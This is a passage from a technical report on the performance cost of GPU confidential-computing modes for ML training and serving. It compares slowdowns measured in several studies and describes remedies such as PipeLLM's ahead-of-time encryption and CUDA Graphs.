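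Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, count one encryption and one decryption at each of the 2(*n* − 1) steps of an exchange among *n* GPUs, or 4(*n* − 1) operations per exchange. The training software divides the gradients into *k* exchanges so that it can start sending some before the rest are ready, which brings the total to 4*k*(*n* − 1). On four GPUs, this is 60 operations for ResNet-50, a small image model with 5 exchanges, and 1,704 for GPT-2-XL, a language model with 142 exchanges.

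Researchers found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average with encryption, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. But they simulated the encryption between GPUs, because NVIDIA had not released a driver for the encrypted multi-GPU design. They wrote CUDA programs to encrypt the traffic on the GPU's processing cores. They checked their method against a real H100, but only with a single GPU, so the check did not cover encrypted traffic between GPUs.

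These slowdowns do not apply to any product NVIDIA has shipped, because Hopper's PPCIe mode leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext and Blackwell encrypts it in dedicated hardware. The simulation is more useful as a warning about the bounce-buffer design NVIDIA originally planned for Hopper, though the H100's own encryption circuits would probably have performed better than the simulation.

Measurements on real systems show much smaller losses. Verma and Drean trained Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 18% when they updated all the weights and by 32% when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA does less computation per step but needs much of the same coordination, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time. These results come from one run in each mode.

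Each small exchange between the H200s took 9 to 13 microseconds longer in confidential mode, even though the data on NVLink was not encrypted. Verma and Drean found a similar delay on Blackwell, where the link is encrypted, and suspect that NVIDIA's closed firmware is the cause. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps using 16-bit numbers took 11% to 13% longer in confidential mode on eight B200s.

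### Why the results differ

The table converts the main results to the share of throughput lost in confidential mode, without special remedies.

| Study | Hardware | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 NVL | One request at a time, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 0% to 7% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 NVL | Llama2 7B, various batches | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, more requests than the GPU could handle | 15% to 17.5% |
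| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s | Training Gemma 4 31B | 18% to 32% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Switching among three models | 31% to 41% |
| Tan and colleagues | H100 | Models larger than GPU memory, in FlexGen | 83% to 88% |
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, simulated encryption | Training GPT-2-XL | 98% |

Swapping makes the biggest difference because it adds gigabytes of data to the formula's first term. Without swapping, the loss depends mostly on how long the GPU works between calls. Larger models, larger batches and longer inputs all increase that time, so the fixed overhead becomes a smaller share of the total. But Qwen3-30B-A3B, though larger, lost more than Mistral-7B. This may be because it uses fewer parameters for each token, but its different request rate and software path could also be responsible.

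The serving software can matter as much as the hardware. On Blackwell, Verma and Drean found that TensorRT-LLM, which NVIDIA has adapted to confidential mode, could reduce the added delay between tokens to about 1%. Ordinary vLLM added about 30% under heavy load and more than 100% under light load. Faster software can also show a larger percentage loss, because a fixed delay is a larger share of a shorter step.

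The effect of the driver version is harder to isolate because none of these studies changed only the driver, but one comparison suggests that it matters. Yang and colleagues used driver 550.127.05 on an H100 and found that copies from pinned and ordinary memory ran at almost the same speed in confidential mode. Verma and Drean used driver 595.71.05 on a B300 and measured 4 to 11 gigabytes per second from pinned memory and 15 from ordinary memory. The GPUs and processors also differed, so the driver may explain only part of the difference in results.

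Some reported losses are measurement errors. In an early test, Asad and Grunseid measured a 16% loss for a workload whose true loss was 2%, because previous programs had left the GPU in an abnormal state. After that, they rebooted the system before every test.

### How PipeLLM encrypts ahead of time

PipeLLM, the system from Tan and colleagues, encrypts the data for upcoming swaps while the GPU is still busy with earlier work. It requires no changes to the language model or the serving program.

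To encrypt data before the program needs it, PipeLLM has to predict what the program will request next. It first separates swaps from other traffic by size, since swaps usually exceed 128 kilobytes and other copies are usually below 8 kilobytes. It then looks for a pattern in the swaps. FlexGen loads a model's layers in the same order each time, so PipeLLM can encrypt the next layer while the GPU works on the current one. vLLM usually brings back the most recently removed conversation first.

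The program might change the data after PipeLLM has encrypted it, so PipeLLM makes the original memory pages read-only. If the program tries to write to one, the processor raises a fault, which signals that the encrypted copy is out of date. This rarely happens because programs do not normally edit weights or cached results while they are in main memory.

#### Recovering from a wrong guess

A wrong guess could ruin more than one block, because the GPU decrypts each message with the next IV in its count. Suppose the next IV is 1, and PipeLLM has encrypted block A with IV 1, B with IV 2 and C with IV 3. The program then asks for C, followed by A, and never asks for B. PipeLLM handles this as follows:

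1. It holds back C, because the GPU is not ready for IV 3.
2. It sends A with IV 1, and the count moves to 2.
3. When the program waits for its copies to finish, PipeLLM sends a one-byte dummy message with IV 2.
4. It sends C with IV 3.

PipeLLM discards the encrypted copy of B, which never left private memory. It can safely change the order of A and C because the program only needs both to arrive before it continues. Sending the dummy message takes far less time than encrypting C again.

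If the count has already passed a block's IV, PipeLLM has to discard its remaining predictions and start again. To make this less likely, it guesses slightly high, which leaves room for small copies it did not predict.

#### The gains

On the H100, Tan and colleagues compared normal confidential mode with PipeLLM. All losses are relative to the same work with the mode off.

| Work | Loss without PipeLLM | Loss with PipeLLM |
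|---|---|---|
| Running models larger than GPU memory in FlexGen | 82.8% to 88.2% | Under 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning OPT-30B | 36.2% | Under 19.6% |
| Serving OPT-30B in vLLM, with swapping | 33.3% to 52.8% | 5.2% to 14.2% |

PipeLLM cannot recover all of the lost speed. Even when CPU encryption no longer slowed them, copies to the confidential GPU reached only about 40 gigabytes per second. PipeLLM also depends less on good predictions than its design suggests. When the researchers made every prediction about the order wrong, performance fell by only 8.3%, because PipeLLM could still use many of the blocks it had prepared.

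A host that recognizes the dummy messages can tell that the program is swapping and how often PipeLLM's predictions are wrong. Tan and colleagues say the security consequences of this leak are unclear. PipeLLM does not help a program that keeps its model and cache on the GPU.

### Other remedies

Encrypting on several CPU cores can speed up transfers if each core uses a different IV and the messages arrive in order. PipeLLM does this when it has to move whole models. In a test with vLLM, however, PipeLLM with two threads outperformed ordinary confidential mode modified to use four. Encrypting data before it is needed can completely hide the encryption delay, which extra cores only shorten.

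Getting the same benefit requires changing the encryption software, as PipeLLM does, because starting more copy threads is not enough. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 10.2 gigabytes per second with either one or four threads, and at 5.4 with sixteen. NVIDIA's software used about one core at a time to encrypt data for each GPU.

Weights do not change between swaps, so reusing old ciphertext would avoid encrypting them again. But the GPU would have to accept the same encrypted message more than once, which would let the host replay old data. Tan and colleagues suggest that future GPUs could support reuse safely with new hardware and software interfaces.

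For models that stay on the GPU, reducing the number of launches with CUDA Graphs helps more than faster encryption would. In a synthetic test with about 181 launches per step, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long without a graph but only 4% longer with one. Real serving programs often divide the work into many smaller graphs, so they gain less. NVIDIA likewise recommends giving Blackwell GPUs more work per launch.

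Programmers can also merge several kernels into one. The first launch of a new kernel is slow, however, and a moderate amount of merging worked best in Yang and colleagues' test. Processing more user requests in each batch has a similar effect without new kernels, but users may wait longer for their answers.

To keep the token copy from blocking the main thread, the serving program can give it to a separate CPU thread, which waits while the main thread prepares the next step. With this and other changes to SGLang, Asad and Grunseid reduced the speed loss to less than 1% when they served Qwen2.5-72B to up to 32 users on one B200. They also replaced CUDA's inaccurate event timers, which the software uses to choose the fastest kernels.

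Keeping data on the GPU is the simplest way to avoid the time spent encrypting each byte. An operator can store weights in a smaller number format, limit the number of conversations so that their caches fit, or dedicate each GPU to one model. Sometimes several models fit at once. The three that Martínez Ibarra and colleagues swapped in and out total about 60 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte H100 could hold them all. That would leave only about 20 gigabytes for caches and other working data, so the server would have to use smaller batches, but it would no longer have to encrypt a whole model each time a user requested a different one.
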